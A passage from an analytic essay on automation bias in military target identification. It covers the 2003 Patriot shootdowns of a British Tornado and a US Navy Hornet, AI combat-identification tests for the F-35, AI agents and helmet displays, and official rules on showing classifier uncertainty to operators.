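During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles, shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait. Its loss has the fuller public account of the two, the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

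The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their system began to track the Tornado. The symbol on their radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The aircraft had just begun its descent, and its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Those criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

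The system queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their rules allowed them to engage such a missile in self-defence.

The Ministry of Defence describes a threat call shown as a single symbol and mentions no confidence level or alternative identity on the crew's screen, though either may have been available. The missing IFF reply did not independently confirm the symbol, because Patriot already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for identifying hostile missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment had written in 1993 that most shooters would hesitate to fire on the basis of a missing reply alone, but here the crew also had a symbol that seemed to explain it.

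The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. On the *Vincennes*, by contrast, the crew misidentified an aircraft that their system was tracking correctly.

This doesn't establish that automation bias caused the shootdown. The crew had a transponder check that agreed with the symbol, and an unbiased crew with the same screen, the same rules and one minute to decide might also have fired. The inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been right, the crew could have lost their radar and perhaps their lives by waiting.

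The inquiry named eight contributory factors. The table's last column is a judgment about what a better display could have done, not one of the inquiry's findings.

| Factor | What went wrong | Could a display have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | A descending aircraft fitted the broad definition of a missile | Partly, by showing "aircraft" as an alternative |
| Rules of engagement | They did not stop the crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft | No |
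| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Partly, by showing how long they could safely wait |
| Battery working alone | Its communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider air picture | Partly, by marking what information was missing |
| Patriot's transponder procedures | Nobody had loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used | Yes, by showing that the system had not tried this mode |
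| The Tornado's transponder | It had a fault, probably in its power supply | Yes, by warning the Tornado's crew |
| Routes and airspace control | The planned route did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were | No |
| Instructions to aircrew | Guidance on flying without a working transponder was misleading | No |

Even the two clearest cases are uncertain. If the transponder had lost all power, it would not have answered in the unencrypted mode either. A warning to the Tornado's crew would have helped only if they had then followed the procedures for a failed transponder, and their guidance on those procedures was misleading.

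The official accounts differ in emphasis. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, the American investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and found no negligence. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause and cited the wide criteria and weak rules of engagement as well as the transponder failure. A more reliable transponder would prevent a repeat of this failure, but the wide criteria would still endanger any other aircraft that didn't reply. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and hit the Tornado from 25 kilometres away.

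The inquiry made 12 recommendations. Those in the Ministry of Defence's summary include research into how the Tornado's transponder fails and closer coordination of airspace. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry added a transponder check after every take-off and a change to make the Tornado's cockpit warning come on in every type of failure. That warning is the only display change among the published recommendations, none of which changes the displays in the Patriot battery that shot the aircraft down. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, did call for more operator control over Patriot, with changes to its software, displays and training.

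The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, shot down in April 2003. The Washington Post (2004) reported the American investigation's finding that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an incoming Iraqi missile. Their agreement would be weak confirmation if all three sites relied on the same kind of software with the same criteria, or if one site's label reached the others over a data link.

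Patriot crews were defending against missiles from the ground, so their problem differed somewhat from a fighter pilot's. A battery can't move in a minute, whereas a pilot can sometimes turn away from a doubtful contact. The cases still show that a single label, a missing reply and a short deadline can occur together outside the laboratory.

### AI identification in the F-35

In a test flight for Lockheed Martin's Project Overwatch demonstration, an AI model put a combat identification on an F-35 pilot's display. Trimble reports in *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID* that the company presented the aircraft's fusion system with a confusing set of inputs. This test is relevant, but a test the manufacturer designed doesn't show how the model would perform against an enemy's deception.

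Lockheed Martin's announcement mentions neither a confidence level nor alternative identities. It describes the model as having "resolved ID ambiguities", which suggests that the software settled the uncertainty instead of showing it to the pilot. That would save the pilot time when the model is right, but if it is wrong, the pilot may not see that the contact was ambiguous.

The company also calls the AI's output an "independent" combat identification. If this means the pilot can see it beside the existing fusion software's identification, a disagreement between the two would be a useful warning, much like NATO's conflict tests. Agreement would be less informative, because both may rely on the same sensors. In its announcement, the company doesn't explain how the two relate on the screen.

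Retraining the model on a new emitter between flights helps against new enemy equipment, but it complicates any confidence display. A calibration check on the old model doesn't automatically apply to the new one, and neither does what a pilot learned about when to trust the old one. Engineers may also have very few recordings of the new emitter for checking the confidence figures. A display could at least mark calls that involve a recently added class.

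The Jerusalem Post reports that for now the pilot will still review the result and take full responsibility for the final decision. The Patriot crew also made the final decision. Whether this review protects anyone depends on how much time the pilot has and what other evidence the display shows. Lockheed Martin describes the flight as a source of data for future development, so Overwatch is not yet evidence about a system in service.

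### AI agents and helmet displays

Other projects may change how many threat calls a pilot has to judge. In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the defence company Helsing flew an AI agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter. It manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated long-range combat and prompted the pilot to fire. A prompt to fire goes further than a threat call because it presupposes the target's identity. To question the identity at that point, a pilot would need a display that makes the evidence for it easy to reach.

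BAE Systems, a British manufacturer, showed a prototype helmet display called Project Intuity at the Farnborough Airshow in July 2026. The company expects fighter pilots' work to grow well beyond flying and to include directing swarms of drones (Sampson, 2026, *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen, BAE bets on new helmet technology*). Drones with their own sensors could provide independent views of a doubtful contact. They could also produce more contacts than one person can check, which would favour designs that interrupt the pilot only for selected calls.

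A helmet display can place a label directly over the aircraft it describes, so the pilot doesn't have to look down. But this placement may also make the label influence the pilot's judgment more, as the experiment with AI advice drawn over the scene suggests.

### What official rules require

Official rules on AI call for understandable systems and trained users but are less specific about how to show uncertainty. The most direct guidance comes from civil aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 document on machine learning calls for systems that can indicate to users how reliable an output is. This comes close to requiring an uncertainty display, but the agency doesn't regulate military aircraft.

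The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It also requires interfaces that operators can readily understand and that give clear feedback on the system's status. But a classifier can be working normally and still be unsure about a particular contact, so a display could show the system's status accurately and omit that the classifier is only 70 percent confident, for example.

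The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. The declaration, which is not legally binding, calls for training that helps people understand a system's abilities and limits well enough to use it with judgment and reduce the risk of automation bias.

Whether training has this effect depends on its content. The Tornado inquiry described the Patriot crew as fully trained, and their training had partly taught them to trust the system. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that after the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army began to include stray friendly vehicles in its exercises so that soldiers could practise holding fire. The equivalent for pilots would be training flights in which the classifier sometimes gives a wrong answer with high confidence.
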